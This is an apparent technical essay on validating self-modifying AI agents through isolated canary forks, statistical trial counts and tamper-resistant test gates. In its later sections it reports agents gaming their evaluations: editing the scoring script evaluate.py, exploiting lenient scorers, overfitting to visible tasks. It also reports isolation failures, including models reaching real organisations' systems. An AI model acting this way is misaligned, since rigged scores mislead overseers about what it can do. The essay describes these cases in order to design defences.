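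*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back 50 times as often. It recommends isolating branches logically even when they physically share data. Ang and colleagues also want performance isolation, so that heavy work on one branch does not slow the others. Without it, a canary that overloads shared storage could slow the live instance without changing any of its data.

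### Credentials and the outside world

A canary may not work at all without credentials. Early Labs in Loom, for example, hung because they had no API key. But sharing the live instance's credentials would let the canary do anything the live instance can, although that authority was meant for only one program. The supervisor should instead issue separate credentials that allow only what the test needs and expire when it ends.

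Exo keeps credentials outside the sandbox's files, so copying the files does not copy the credentials. Krentsel and colleagues add that credentials may still enter the model's context if the agent has permission to read them. A fork of the conversation would then contain them too.

The supervisor cannot copy the outside world, so deleting a fork does not cancel a payment the fork has made. Dong and colleagues note that a sandbox can safely repeat some requests after a restore, such as calls to a language model or package downloads. Changes to remote data need other measures, such as using a transaction that the service can cancel, holding back output until the outcome is certain, or compensating for the first action with a later one.

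### Two assistants and one mailbox

For example, an assistant might answer a small company's email. It checks for unread messages every minute, replies to them and keeps notes on customers. A candidate build changes how it summarises long threads. At nine o'clock the supervisor forks the assistant with its conversation, notes and mailbox password.

At 9:01, after the fork, a customer asks for a refund. The original assistant and the canary both read the message and reply, possibly offering different amounts. Before the fork, the assistant had also promised to send the customer an invoice at ten, so at ten the customer gets two. This can happen even if the changed build works correctly, because the canary was given a copy of the unfinished job along with the notes.

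Even if the canary can't send mail, it can interfere with the live assistant by reading the same inbox. In IMAP, a common protocol for reading email, fetching a message's text normally marks the message as read. If the canary fetches the refund request first, the live assistant finds no unread message, and the customer gets no reply.

The supervisor has several ways to prevent such effects, but each also makes the test less realistic.

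A *stub* replaces the send tool. It saves each message and returns "sent", so the gate can inspect the replies and no customer receives them. But the replies never appear in the mailbox's Sent folder. If the assistant checks that folder to see what it has already answered, it may write the same reply again, and the gate could reject the candidate for a fault the stub caused.

*Recorded responses* replace the mail server with answers saved from an earlier session. The new build and the baseline copy can receive the same answers on every run, but the recordings cover only requests that the old build made. If the new summariser fetches a whole thread where the old one fetched only the latest message, it will have no recording to use.

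A *test account* is a real mailbox filled with copied messages, in which the company has replaced customers' addresses with ones it controls. Read marks and the Sent folder work normally, but no customer will write back to complain if a refund is wrong.

A *read-only credential* lets the canary work with current mail, provided it also prevents the canary from marking messages as read. But any attempt to send mail fails, which would not happen in normal use, so everything the canary does afterwards may be a reaction to that error.

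*Blocking the network* can also stop actions that the other measures miss, such as opening a confirmation link in an email. The supervisor must leave a route to the language model, or the assistant cannot work, but any tool that looks things up online will still fail.

For a change to thread summaries, the best choice is probably a test account filled with recent long threads, with network access limited to the model and the test mail server. The canary can reveal a bad summary or a wrong reply without contacting any customers. The supervisor should also redirect or cancel any unfinished jobs the canary inherited. If the candidate changed the sending code instead, the test should include at least one real delivery to an address the company owns.

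### When isolation fails

Razzhigaev and colleagues report two isolation failures in their tests of Ouroboros. Early runs on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research and other tools, inherited the operator's home directory. When the agent retried a task, it could put the task's files on the operator's desktop. Later versions gave the runs separate directories for user files and attachments. The researchers say this fixed the observed problem, but that complete isolation requires a stronger sandbox, because a rule about where files belong does not stop a program from writing elsewhere.

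Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stores its session transcripts in the user's home directory by default. A canary that inherits that directory from the live agent could therefore share the live agent's transcripts, even if the two use separate copies of the source.

The other failure occurred during development for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks in virtual machines. Resetting a virtual machine changed its network address, but the part of the harness that carried out the task kept using the old one. Simultaneous runs could then act on the wrong machine. Razzhigaev and colleagues eliminated this failure by publishing and verifying the new address after every reset. In canary validation, the wrong machine might be the live one, and the gate would also evaluate the canary using work done on a different machine.

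Mistakes like these can also harm outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how misconfigured tests let Claude models reach the internet and break into the systems of three real organisations.

The supervisor can check the isolation before giving the canary any work. It can write a random string to a file in the fork's home directory, then read the file through the same path and network address that the canary will use. If the string is missing or different, the canary is about to work in the wrong place. This check would have exposed both Ouroboros failures if the supervisor had repeated it after every reset. From inside the fork, the supervisor should also try to open an outside website and send a message from the real mailbox to the operator. If either attempt succeeds, the supervisor should cancel the test.

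## How are the old and new versions compared, and how many trials does a verdict need?

Once the fork is isolated, the supervisor needs tasks for the canary to run and a baseline to compare the results with. Some faults show up on the first task, such as read_file returning an error on every call. Other faults are harder to see because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. An agent may fail a task and then pass it with no change to its code, so a single failure could be a regression or bad luck.

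### Where the test work comes from

The supervisor can take test inputs from a fixed test suite, from recordings of past work (replay), from copies of current work (a shadow run), or from a small share of the live work.

A fixed test suite gives every build the same tasks with known answers, so results are easy to compare. But it covers only the cases that somebody thought of, and an agent that faces the same tasks every round may tailor its edits to them.

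Replay uses real past inputs. For the email assistant, these might be last month's messages, including the forwarded threads and half-finished complaints that nobody would think to write for a test. The supervisor also doesn't have to wait for new mail.

In a shadow run, customers see and respond to only the live assistant's replies. Suppose it offers a customer a $20 refund and the canary would have offered $50. If the customer accepts the $20, the canary receives a reply to an offer it never made. Shadow runs therefore suit jobs that end after one reply better than long conversations. They also roughly double the model bill, since two builds process every message.

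To see how customers react to the candidate's own replies, the supervisor has to give it a share of live work. A company with heavy traffic can collect thousands of trials in minutes from 5% of its requests, but an assistant that handles 100 emails a day would need 12 days to collect 60 trials at that rate. The supervisor should choose the emails at random, so that the candidate doesn't get an unusually easy set, and keep each conversation with one version. Because the candidate's mistakes can reach real people in this test, it makes sense to run it only after the candidate has passed the safer ones.

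### Where replay stops working

A recorded agent session is a chain of actions and results:

a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₙ, oₙ

Here a is an action, such as reading a file, and o is its result. During replay, the candidate gets the original task and chooses its own actions. As long as those actions match the recording, the recorded results are the right ones to return. The recording may have no result for the first action that differs.

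A recording can also contain a result that looks usable but is wrong. Suppose the old build changed line 12 of a file, ran the tests and got two failures. The candidate changes line 40 instead and runs the same tests. The recording has an entry for "run the tests", but that result came from the old build's edit. If the replay program returns it, the gate counts two failures against the candidate, even though the candidate's edit may have fixed them.

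The candidate rarely matches a long session from start to finish. If it has a 95% chance of repeating the recorded action at each step, it matches all 50 steps of a session only 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰), and the first mismatch comes at step 20 on average.

Researchers faced this problem with security patches before today's agents existed. *Toward Trustworthy Mutable Replay for Security Patches* (2015) says that conventional record-and-replay can't generate tests for candidate patches. The tool it describes splices the changed functions into the recorded program, reuses the recorded memory and imitates the recorded environment. Kravets and Tsafrir, in *Feasibility of Mutable Replay for Automated Regression Testing of Security Updates*, likewise propose replaying a program before and after a patch, with a comparison that tolerates legitimate differences. Such replay is more promising for a patch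 that changes one function than for an agent with a new prompt, which may act differently from its first step.

One workaround for agents is to test single decisions. The supervisor shows the candidate the recorded session up to some step, asks for the next action, and then continues with the recorded action whatever the candidate chose. Each decision is therefore based on a real history. But the candidate's mistakes never affect later steps, so this test would miss a read_file change that slowly corrupts the files the agent is editing.

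The other workaround is to restore a fork to its state at the start of the session and let the candidate act there. The recording supplies only the task, and the tests run on the candidate's own edit. This works well for files and databases, but it can't recreate a customer who replied during the original session.

### Running both versions on the same input

*Tandem execution* runs the old and new versions side by side on the same input and compares their behavior as they run. Most such systems compare *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to read a file or send data over a network. If both versions make the same calls with the same data, they look the same to anyone using them.

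The comparison needs a rule for which differences are acceptable, because an update is meant to change something. Maurer and Brumley (2012), in *Tachyon*, consider a security patch safe if the old and new versions differ only on attack inputs. Their system tests patches this way on running Linux programs, without needing the source code. The rule suits security patches, which should stop an attack and change nothing else, but it wouldn't suit a new feature.

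*Mvedsua* (Pina, Andronidis and colleagues) extended tandem execution to ordinary updates of running servers. The system forks the server. The original, called the leader, continues to serve clients, while the fork, called the follower, loads the new code and converts the data in its memory to the new format. The leader writes each system call and its result to a shared buffer. The follower must make the same call with the same arguments, then gets the result from the buffer instead of from the operating system, so the client never receives two replies. If the calls differ unexpectedly, the system kills the follower and the old version continues without losing data.

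A programmer marks a difference as intended by writing a rewrite rule. Pina and colleagues give the example of a small database whose old version stores a value with the command PUT. The new version adds PUT-number, which also records the value's type. When a client sends PUT-number, the old version rejects it, but the new version stores the value and its type. If that difference were ignored, the two versions would hold different data and respond differently to later, ordinary requests. The rule therefore replaces the command sent to the follower, here the new version, with an invalid one, so that both versions reject the command they receive.

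Pina and colleagues tested 18 updates on three servers. The 13 updates to Vsftpd, a file-transfer server, needed 11 rules in total, though six of those updates needed none. The three updates to Redis, an in-memory database, needed only one rule, because one release had swapped the order of two system calls. The two updates to Memcached, a caching server, needed no rules but required changes to 114 lines of each version's code.

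These rules limit what a canary can test. While the old version leads, the follower never executes PUT-number, so the test can find regressions in old features but doesn't try the new one. Operators can later swap the roles so that the new version leads and runs the new command for real clients.

The system caught three kinds of fault in these tests. The first was a bug in a Redis update that crashed the server when a client used a certain command on the wrong type of data. The bug was real, but every release tested had it, so the researchers removed it from the old version to make the update introduce it. The follower crashed without disrupting clients. The second fault was in the code that converted Memcached's memory, which freed memory that a library was still using. The third was a timing fault, which went away after at most eight retries of the update.

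Comparing the versions cut throughput by 52% on Memcached, 42% on Redis and 25% on Vsftpd. With no update in progress, the loss was 3–9%. These are worst-case figures, since the test client ran on the same machine as the server and no network delay hid the slowdown. An earlier system, Mx, made both versions wait for each other at every system call, and Redis ran 3 to 16 times slower. The buffer avoids most of that waiting. It comes from *VARAN the Unbelievable*, in which Hosek and Cadar describe a monitor designed to avoid both the large slowdowns and the intrusive kernel changes of existing monitors.

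Comparing system calls does not work for web browsers. A browser compiles JavaScript while it runs and uses timing to decide which parts to optimise, so two copies of the same browser can make different system calls while showing the same page. *Dynamic Software Updates for Unmodified Browsers through Multi-Version Execution* (Venkateshwaran, Kidane and Pina, 2021) therefore uses JavaScript events, such as clicks and expiring timers. Its system, Sinatra, records these events in the old browser, runs them in the same order in the new one, and gives both browsers the same list of random numbers. The user compares the two windows by eye, with no automatic check, and presses a button when satisfied with the new one.

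Venkateshwaran and colleagues tested Sinatra with a text editor, a drawing program and two games, on Firefox and Chrome. It added at most 17.38 milliseconds to the handling of an event. The new browser took up to 13 seconds to catch up in the background, and the switch interrupted the user for about a third of a second. The experiments measured speed and memory use, but did not test whether a user would spot a bad update. The prototype ran only on static pages whose scripts make no network requests, which excludes much of the web.

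An agent is more like the browser than the file-transfer server, because two copies of the same build can send a model the same prompt and get different replies, and their actions soon diverge. Whenever both versions send an identical prompt, the supervisor could give the canary the model reply that the old build received, much as Mvedsua does with the results of system calls. That should work for a change to how a tool saves its files. If the candidate changes the prompt itself, the prompts won't match, and the gate has to count how often each version finishes the job correctly.

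### Comparing with a fresh copy of the old build

Comparing the canary with the live instance can be misleading, even though the live instance is already running and has a record of successes and failures. The live instance may have been running for weeks and the canary for a few minutes, so the live instance may be faster because its caches are full, or slower because it has leaked memory. Its record also comes from different tasks, perhaps from before the model provider changed something.

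A *baseline copy* removes most of these differences. The supervisor starts the unchanged build from the same saved state as the canary, at the same time and on similar hardware, and gives both the same tasks. The edit is then the only planned difference between the two runs.

Suppose the live assistant has leaked so much memory that it times out on a fifth of its tasks and completes 75% of them. The canary completes 85% and looks like an improvement. A baseline copy, also freshly started, completes 90%, so the apparent gain came from the restart and the edit made the assistant worse.

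Pina and colleagues had a similar problem with Memcached. Its network event library handles events in rotation and keeps track of which comes next. The updated follower lacked that record, so it handled the same events in a different order, and the monitor reported differences that the new code hadn't caused. They fixed this by resetting the record in the leader too, so that both versions started from the same point in the rotation.

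### How many trials are enough?

The simplest verdict comes from a canary that never fails. If a build fails each trial independently with probability p, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 1%, and 30 put it below about 10%. When there are very few trials, the approximation overstates this upper limit. The Self-Healing Harness, a system for repairing agent harnesses, replays at most five sessions per round, and even by the exact calculation, five sessions without a failure only put the failure rate below about 45%.

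The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the work the agent will do. Replaying one email 300 times mostly measures how the agent handles that email, so it does not give 300 useful trials. Even 300 useful trials cannot rule out a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks or only after a week of running.

Most agents fail some tasks whatever their build, so the gate usually has to compare two success rates. Call them p₁ for the baseline and p₂ for the canary. The number of trials that each version needs is roughly

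n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, which wrongly reports a difference in 5% of comparisons between equally good builds. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% *power*, meaning the test detects a real fall of the assumed size 80% of the time.

| Success rate falls from 90% to | Trials per version, rounded |
|---|---|
| 85% | 680 |
| 80% | 200 |
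| 70% | 60 |
| 50% | 20 |

Small regressions are much more expensive to detect than large ones. Detecting the fall to 85% would take 1,360 runs. At Exo's cost of 14 cents per AppWorld task, those runs would cost about $190, compared with $3.71 for the agent's entire combat run. At Loom's average of 36 seconds per job, they would take over 13 hours one after another. With 80% power, one in five regressions of this size would still go undetected.

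Using the same tasks for both versions reduces the number. Tasks that both versions pass, or that both fail, reveal nothing about the difference between them. What counts is the share of tasks that newly fail, b, and the share that newly pass, c:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c) / (b − c)²

If 7% of tasks newly fail and 2% newly pass, the success rate has again fallen by 5 points, but detecting the drop takes only about 280 pairs, or 560 runs instead of 1,360.

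Pairing helps more when the agent's results are more repeatable. If chance flips another 5% of the tasks in each direction, so that 12% newly fail and 7% newly pass, the gate needs about 600 pairs. If the two versions' results on each task were unrelated, pairing would save no trials. The supervisor can measure this noise before testing any candidate by running two baseline copies on the same tasks and counting how often their results differ.

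Testing on relevant tasks can reduce the number of trials far more. Suppose the new read_file affects only the 10% of tasks that involve editing files, and cuts their success rate from 90% to 40%. Across all tasks this is the same 5-point fall, which takes 680 trials per version to detect. On editing tasks alone, about a dozen per version would be enough. The change may also break tasks that nobody thought were relevant, so some trials should still come from the whole range of work.

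Small samples can also fail to show a significant difference when the canary is much worse. If each version gets 20 tasks, and the baseline completes 18 and the canary 17, the 95% interval for the difference, ignoring pairing, runs from a fall of about 25 percentage points to a gain of about 15. A gate that rejects only significantly worse candidates would adopt this one, and almost any other, because it ran so few trials. It is safer to set the largest acceptable fall in advance and adopt a candidate only if the interval excludes anything worse. If both builds really succeed 90% of the time, an unpaired comparison needs about 565 trials per version to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point fall.

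For most edits to a small agent, a canary can realistically detect breakage and large regressions. Detecting small regressions takes either very many trials or tasks chosen to expose them.

### What changes when there are many candidates

A self-modifying agent may propose dozens of edits, and each one is another chance for a wrong verdict. If the gate passes 5% of harmful candidates, the chance that at least one of 20 harmful candidates gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

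To keep that total chance at 5%, the supervisor can divide that 5% by the number of candidates, which leaves 0.25% for each of 20. If the gate requires a run with no failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 6/n, so ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 600 trials instead of 300. An agent that edits itself indefinitely has no final number of candidates to divide by, but the supervisor could set an error budget for each month.

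Retries also make it easier for a faulty build to pass. If the gate requires five successful tasks in a row, a build that fails 20% of its tasks has a 33% chance of passing on the first attempt. If the agent may resubmit it after a failure, it has a 70% chance of passing within three attempts. The gate should therefore combine the results of all attempts instead of starting again each time.

Picking the best of many candidates also inflates its score. The winner is usually both good and lucky, so its score tends to drop somewhat on new tasks.

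### Staged testing in the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which created one new agent in each of 80 iterations. Test results were noisy, but testing every agent fully would have been too expensive, so they tested in stages and ran more trials on the agents that did well.

On SWE-bench, each new agent first tried 10 tasks to check that it could still edit a codebase. Those that could went on to 50 more. An agent that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the best two so far got another 140, for a total of 200. The researchers chose the 40% threshold by rule of thumb, based on the noise they had seen in trial runs.

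Testing all 80 agents on 200 tasks each would have taken 16,000 task runs. Testing them all on 60 tasks each takes 4,800, plus 140 more for each agent that reaches the last stage. Even so, running the whole system once took about two weeks.

The extra trials made the top scores more reliable. An agent with a true solve rate of 40% will typically score within about 12 percentage points of that rate on a sample of 60 tasks, and within about 7 points on a sample of 200.

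The results date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones used. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%, a gain far too large to be noise. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming tasks in several languages, the agents used o3-mini for the tasks, and the best score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a sample of 50 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on the full Polyglot benchmark. The first agent scored 14.2%, almost the same as before, but the best one scored 30.7%, a drop of 7 points. A drop would be expected if the best agent had been partly lucky on the 50-task sample, though with so few tasks, ordinary sampling error could also explain it. The sample had exaggerated the gain, but the best agent still scored more than twice as high as the first.

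The first stage on Polyglot was especially noisy. An agent had to solve at least five of 10 tasks (more than 40%) to continue to the 50-task sample. If the 10 tasks were a random draw, an agent with a true success rate of 50% would fail this stage 38% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% would pass it 15% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also tested each winner on the other benchmark, which had not been used to select it. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. The best Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On 200 tasks, the second gain could be due to chance. A gate could run a smaller version of this test by reserving some tasks for candidates that have passed everything else.

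Staged testing is easy to apply to canary validation. A candidate might run one task to show that it works at all, then ten alongside a baseline copy, and a few hundred only if it changes something far-reaching, such as the code that assembles the model's input. The early stages should only be able to reject. If the gate can also accept at any stage, each check of the results gives a bad candidate another chance to pass by luck.

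The Darwin Gödel Machine can tolerate mistakes that a live agent can't, because it keeps an archive of every agent that still compiles and can edit code, and may build on any of them. In a comparison run without the archive, Zhang and colleagues always continued from the newest version that could still edit code. One poor edit then made later improvements harder, and the system did worse overall. A self-modifying agent whose gate checks only basic function faces much the same problem, because it also builds on its newest working version.

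The archive also showed that a worse version can be a useful starting point. At iterations 4 and 56 of the SWE-bench run, the new agent scored below its parent, but its line later produced an agent better than all its predecessors. A gate should keep such a version out of live use, but the supervisor can still save its code as a starting point for a later candidate.

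## What stops a system from weakening the test it must pass?

If an agent can edit the test files, the scoring code or the acceptance threshold, a candidate can pass by making the test easier. Baselines and trial counts don't prevent this.

A system can weaken its own test by accident. Adding line numbers to read_file made Loom's old expected outputs wrong, so the Lab had a good reason to update them. If it had also replaced the exact comparison with a check that read_file returns some text, all 90 tests would still have passed. The looser test would then have gone live with the tool, and the suite would have passed a later edit that made read_file drop the last line of every file.

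Selecting edits by score can also weaken the test. A system that keeps the highest-scoring edits will keep one that makes a test easier just as readily as one that improves the agent, because both raise the score.

### Keeping the scoring files out of reach

The obvious remedy is to keep the test where the agent cannot edit it. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed this protection in *Harmony Harness*. In their system, a language model rewrites an agent's harness over several generations, and each version is scored on whether the code the agent writes with it works and resists attack. Normally, each evaluation runs in an isolated container without network access, and the system saves the scoring files before every edit and restores them afterwards. Without the container and the restore step, the agent immediately targeted the scoring script, evaluate.py, and the reported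 scores were 100% on every measure.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can edit its own prompts, tools, notes and improvement procedure. The scorers, hidden tests and budget are in a kernel that the agent cannot write to. The agent may edit anything it might have a legitimate reason to change, except what would let it change its own grade. Before testing an edit, the kernel checks that it touches only permitted paths, changes at most 12 files and leaves every kernel file the same, byte for byte. The kernel also keeps its own record of tool calls instead of relying on the agent's account.

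This rule is hard to apply to Loom's test file, because the Lab had a legitimate reason to change the file, but it also determined the grade.

The running installation also has to enforce the boundary. Krentsel and colleagues say Exo's development configuration is broadly writable and does not enforce the separation between the agent and its protected mechanisms. An agent in that configuration could in principle edit the guardian meant to check it.

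Even a well-protected gate can fail if its acceptance rule is bad. In another run, Yu and colleagues left all their protections on but let the agent read the grader's raw error output. The system accepted any new version that did not lower the share of tasks with working code. The winning agent got a perfect score for both function and security on 30 tasks, of which the original harness had solved 46.7%. But when the researchers inspected the code it had written, they found that it was not secure. They blame the acceptance rule, which relied on scores from the same tasks the agent was trying to improve on.

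### Hidden test cases

A gate can avoid that mistake by keeping some tasks hidden from the agent. Yu and colleagues held back 60 tasks, half of them with kinds of crash that did not occur in the visible tasks. The results on these unfamiliar tasks were much less impressive:

| System | Security on visible tasks, before and after | Security on unfamiliar tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 56.7% → 76.7% | 46.7% → 46.7% |
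| Harmony Harness | 56.7% → 93.3% | 46.7% → 66.7% |

Each group has only 30 tasks, so 20 points is six tasks. Still, the code shows why the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain disappeared. Several of its versions had hard-coded assumptions into the harness based on the most common bugs in the visible tasks. One assumed that every task involved the same kind of memory error, reached through the same text-decoding code.

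Yu and colleagues used the hidden tasks only to measure the finished systems. A gate would use them for every decision, so an agent that resubmits slightly different versions can gradually learn what passes, even if it never sees a task. The supervisor can slow this by returning only "accepted" or "rejected" and by regularly replacing some of the hidden tasks.

Hidden tasks also do not help if the scoring rule has a loophole. Ganesan gave his agents a public score and kept a private one. They still exploited lenient scoring four times, usually within one iteration, and two of the private test sets remained exploitable for a full iteration before he fixed them. The agents were working on research problems at the time, not editing their harness, but a gate with a similar loophole would be just as easy to exploit. Two of the cases were:

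- One task was to build the smallest neural network that adds 10-digit numbers, measured by its number of parameters. An agent turned four parameters into constants in the program, which the scorer did not count, and reported a network with one parameter. The true number was five.
- Another task was to find signs of planets in measurements of stars' brightness. The scorer put no cap on the credit for dips in brightness that occurred only once or twice. An agent noted this in its notebook and submitted 279 of them.

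On tasks with an exact checking program, the private score came from rerunning the program that produced the public score, so it had the same loopholes. Across the first fourteen research problems, 39 runs beat their starting solution. In eight of those runs, some or all of the gain came from a flaw in a scorer that Ganesan later fixed.

Zhang and colleagues report a similar incident in the Darwin Gödel Machine. One agent satisfied a check without solving the underlying problem, even though agents cannot edit the archive or the rule that chooses which agent to build on.

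A reviewer can look for tailoring before any test runs. In Harmony Harness, a language model reads each diff and estimates the risk that the edit suits only the visible tasks. The model isn't shown the failures that prompted the edit, because it could use them to justify almost any change as a sensible repair. To test this reviewer, Yu and colleagues designed a study that plants 11 kinds of tailoring in real edits, from task names in the code to habits that merely suit the visible tasks. It also includes four harmless edits that look suspicious, as controls. Yu and colleagues give no detection rates, and they note that the study covers only the kinds of tailoring they thought of. They use the reviewer as a first screen that takes little compute, and still rely on the hidden tasks as a later check.

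### Rules on removing tests

Some tests must be kept with the code they test. Harmony Harness starts with a self-test inside the editable package. It runs the agent's loop with a scripted stand-in for the language model and checks that the loop stops within its budget and changes some files. Without this test, a general error handler could hide a broken tool interface, and a whole generation would score zero.

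Since the agent can edit these self-tests, it could delete a test that it fails. Yu and colleagues therefore require every named assertion (a statement that must be true for the test to pass) in the parent's self-tests to also exist in the child. A program checks this by comparing the two versions' source code without running it. A child that fails this or any other validation check gets one attempt at repair. If it fails again, the system rejects it and restores the last valid parent.

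As described, the rule requires an assertion to exist but not to keep its meaning. A child could keep the assertion that the loop stops within its budget and raise the budget from 10 steps to 10,000. The rule can also be too strict. If the agent no longer needs a tool, the assertions about that tool must stay and the child must still pass them, so the agent has to keep the tool or make the assertions meaningless.

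A supervisor could avoid both problems by running the parent's tests on the child, from a copy the child cannot edit. Somebody would have to approve an exception for each old test that fails. For Loom's change, the old read_file tests would fail, and the reviewer would confirm that the new line numbers explain every failure. Loosening a test in the child would have no effect, because the supervisor would still run the old version.

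### A fingerprint of the reviewed change

If the code changes between approval and adoption, the system may adopt changes that were never reviewed. Ouroboros guards against this by comparing fingerprints of the diff from before and after its review panel reads it. A match shows that the text is the same, but the panel could still have judged it badly.

The fingerprint covers only the diff, so if a test reads its expected answers from another file, changing that file can weaken the test without changing the fingerprint. Ganesan's byte-for-byte comparison of kernel files checks for changes to the gate instead of the candidate. A supervisor could combine the two checks by storing fingerprints of the candidate, the tests and the threshold with each verdict. If somebody later discovered that a test had become too easy, they could then look up which builds had passed the weak version.

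### Human approval

A person can catch changes that no rule covers, but cannot study every edit when a system makes dozens. Ganesan's kernel therefore sends edits for human review only when something looks unusual. If an edit to the agent raises the score by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the kernel holds it for a person to review instead of activating it.

This check can catch a sudden jump in score only if the existing score leaves room for one. So far the gate has tested one edit that the system derived from its own experience. The existing version had already scored 0.927 on one set of tasks and 1.000 on the held-out set, so even cheating to a perfect score could have added only 0.073, far too little to trigger a review. The gate rejected the edit because it made the agent 2.02 times as expensive to run, above the limit of 1.5.

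The hold also misses slow decline. The gate compares each edit with the current version and allows a fall of up to 0.03 as noise. In the worst case, ten accepted edits could lower the score by 0.3 without anyone reviewing them. Five edits that each multiplied the cost by the permitted 1.5 would make the agent 7.6 times as expensive (1.5⁵). Also comparing each candidate with a fixed older build would reveal both kinds of drift.

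Reviewers should also read what the agent writes about its own work. In two of Ganesan's four cases, the agents' notes or reports described the loophole before he found it in the scores. Reading them takes little effort, but it only helps when the agent writes the loophole down.

Krentsel and colleagues suggest that a future guardian could show a person the proposed change, the evidence for it and the test results before activating it. The guardian should show changes to tests separately, because one loosened assertion is easy to miss among hundreds of lines of new code.

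### How can the gate itself change?

A gate that never changes eventually tests for the wrong thing. Suppose the email assistant's company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14. An old test still requires a refund on day 20, so the gate rejects a candidate that follows the new policy and accepts one that still follows the old one. Somebody has to be able to update the test, and that access also lets them weaken it.

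The most cautious option is to let only people change the gate. Ganesan rewrote the scorer for the planet search four times, twice to close loopholes that agents had exploited and twice to fix errors he found himself. He then tried the final version on cases with known answers. It accepted 47 of 60 known planet candidates from one kind of observation and 30 of 49 known planets from another, and it rejected all 80 random fakes. The test needed known planets as well as fakes, because a scorer that rejected everything would also have rejected all 80 fakes. The drawback of letting only people change the gate is that agents can exploit each loophole until a person notices it.

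A second option lets the agent add tests but not remove or edit any. This is safe if the gate requires a candidate to pass every test. Let A(T) be the set of builds that pass every test in the collection T. If T′ contains all of T and some new tests, then

A(T′) ⊆ A(T)

If a build must pass every test and the agent can add tests but not remove them, adding tests cannot let in a build that the old gate would have rejected, because every build that passes the larger collection also passes the smaller one. This argument fails if the gate uses an average. Suppose it requires 85% and a candidate passes 80 of 100 tests. If the agent adds 50 easy tests that the candidate passes, the score rises to 130 of 150, or about 87%, and the gate accepts the candidate. Even when every test is compulsory, a mistaken new test can block good candidates, and the agent cannot remove it.

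Krentsel and colleagues suggest that the agent could propose tests as it encounters failures, while an independent person or system authorises changes to the acceptance criteria. For example, the email assistant might turn a customer's complaint into a test, and a manager would decide whether the expected reply is right and how many failures are acceptable. This uses what the agent learns from its failures without letting it set its own pass mark. Krentsel and colleagues have not built this, and it would still need an independent judge with time to review each proposal.

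Ganesan tried replacing that judge with automatic checks. In his system's autonomous mode, one agent chooses a research problem and writes the program that will score the solutions. The kernel runs this program on at least four cases with known outcomes. A second agent then tries to write invalid solutions that the program accepts, and the kernel runs those too. Outside this mode, a scoring program that an agent proposes takes effect only after a person approves it.

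In each of three runs, the second agent wrote 18 to 24 invalid solutions, and the scoring programs rejected all of them. The second agent also found that one task cited an outdated record. Otherwise, a solution that only matched published work could have passed as a discovery.

The checks missed a scoring program that ranked solutions backwards. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. Because the agent had entered the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, a solution with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The program correctly distinguished valid solutions from invalid ones, but nobody had tested whether better solutions scored higher. Ganesan had made the same mistake on an earlier task, so human approval would not necessarily have caught it. He now plans to check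 the order of the scores as well.

A supervisor for canary validation could test a new gate in much the same way. It would keep a few old builds with known faults, such as a read_file that damages files, and some builds that work. The new gate should reject the faulty builds, accept the working ones and score better builds higher. This test can't cover faults that nobody has seen yet, but it would expose a gate that had become much too lenient or had its scores reversed.

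A single proposal should not change both the gate and the agent, because a candidate that fails the current gate could then pass the new one. The supervisor should use known builds to decide whether to adopt the new gate before it tests the candidate.

The live build also needs retesting, because it passed only the old gate. Ganesan's kernel stores the raw output of each scoring run, so it can recalculate old scores without new runs when he corrects a scoring range, but new tests still require new runs. If the live build fails a new test, the supervisor must either keep a build with a known fault or return to an earlier one, which may fail the test too.

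## How does the new version take over, and what can a rollback restore?

When the gate accepts a candidate, the supervisor can promote the code by starting the new build on the live instance's current state. It can instead promote the copy by making the live instance out of the canary, which keeps the conversation, files and notes it had at the end of the test. The choice matters because the live instance has kept working since the copy was made.

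### Promoting the code or the copy

Suppose the email assistant's canary test takes 15 minutes.

| Time | Live instance | Canary |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The supervisor forks it | Starts with the same notes and conversation |
| 9:05 | Promises a customer a $20 refund by noon and makes a note of it | Answers a recorded complaint |
| 9:10 | Saves another customer's new address | Saves a note about an invented customer |
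| 9:15 | Continues working | Passes the test |

If the supervisor promotes the copy, the assistant forgets the refund and the new address, and remembers a fictional customer. If it promotes only the code, the assistant keeps all its real work, but the new build starts with notes and messages it was never tested on. The refund thread might be longer than any thread in the test, and the new summariser might drop the promise.

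Promoting the code is usually better because it only risks a fault, while promoting the copy is certain to lose 15 minutes of work. The supervisor can reduce the risk by making a second fork at 9:15 and giving the candidate one short job on it. If the job takes 30 seconds, the state used for the test is only 30 seconds out of date when it ends. To remove this 30-second gap, the supervisor has to stop the live instance from taking new work during the last check. An email assistant can easily pause, since messages can wait in the inbox, but an agent repairing a failing service may not be able to.

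The copy is worth promoting if it has kept up with the live instance. In the tandem execution described earlier, the follower handles the same client requests as the leader, so little or nothing is lost when they swap roles. An agent's canary rarely keeps up, because its actions soon differ from the live instance's.

### Restarting, or exchanging two installations

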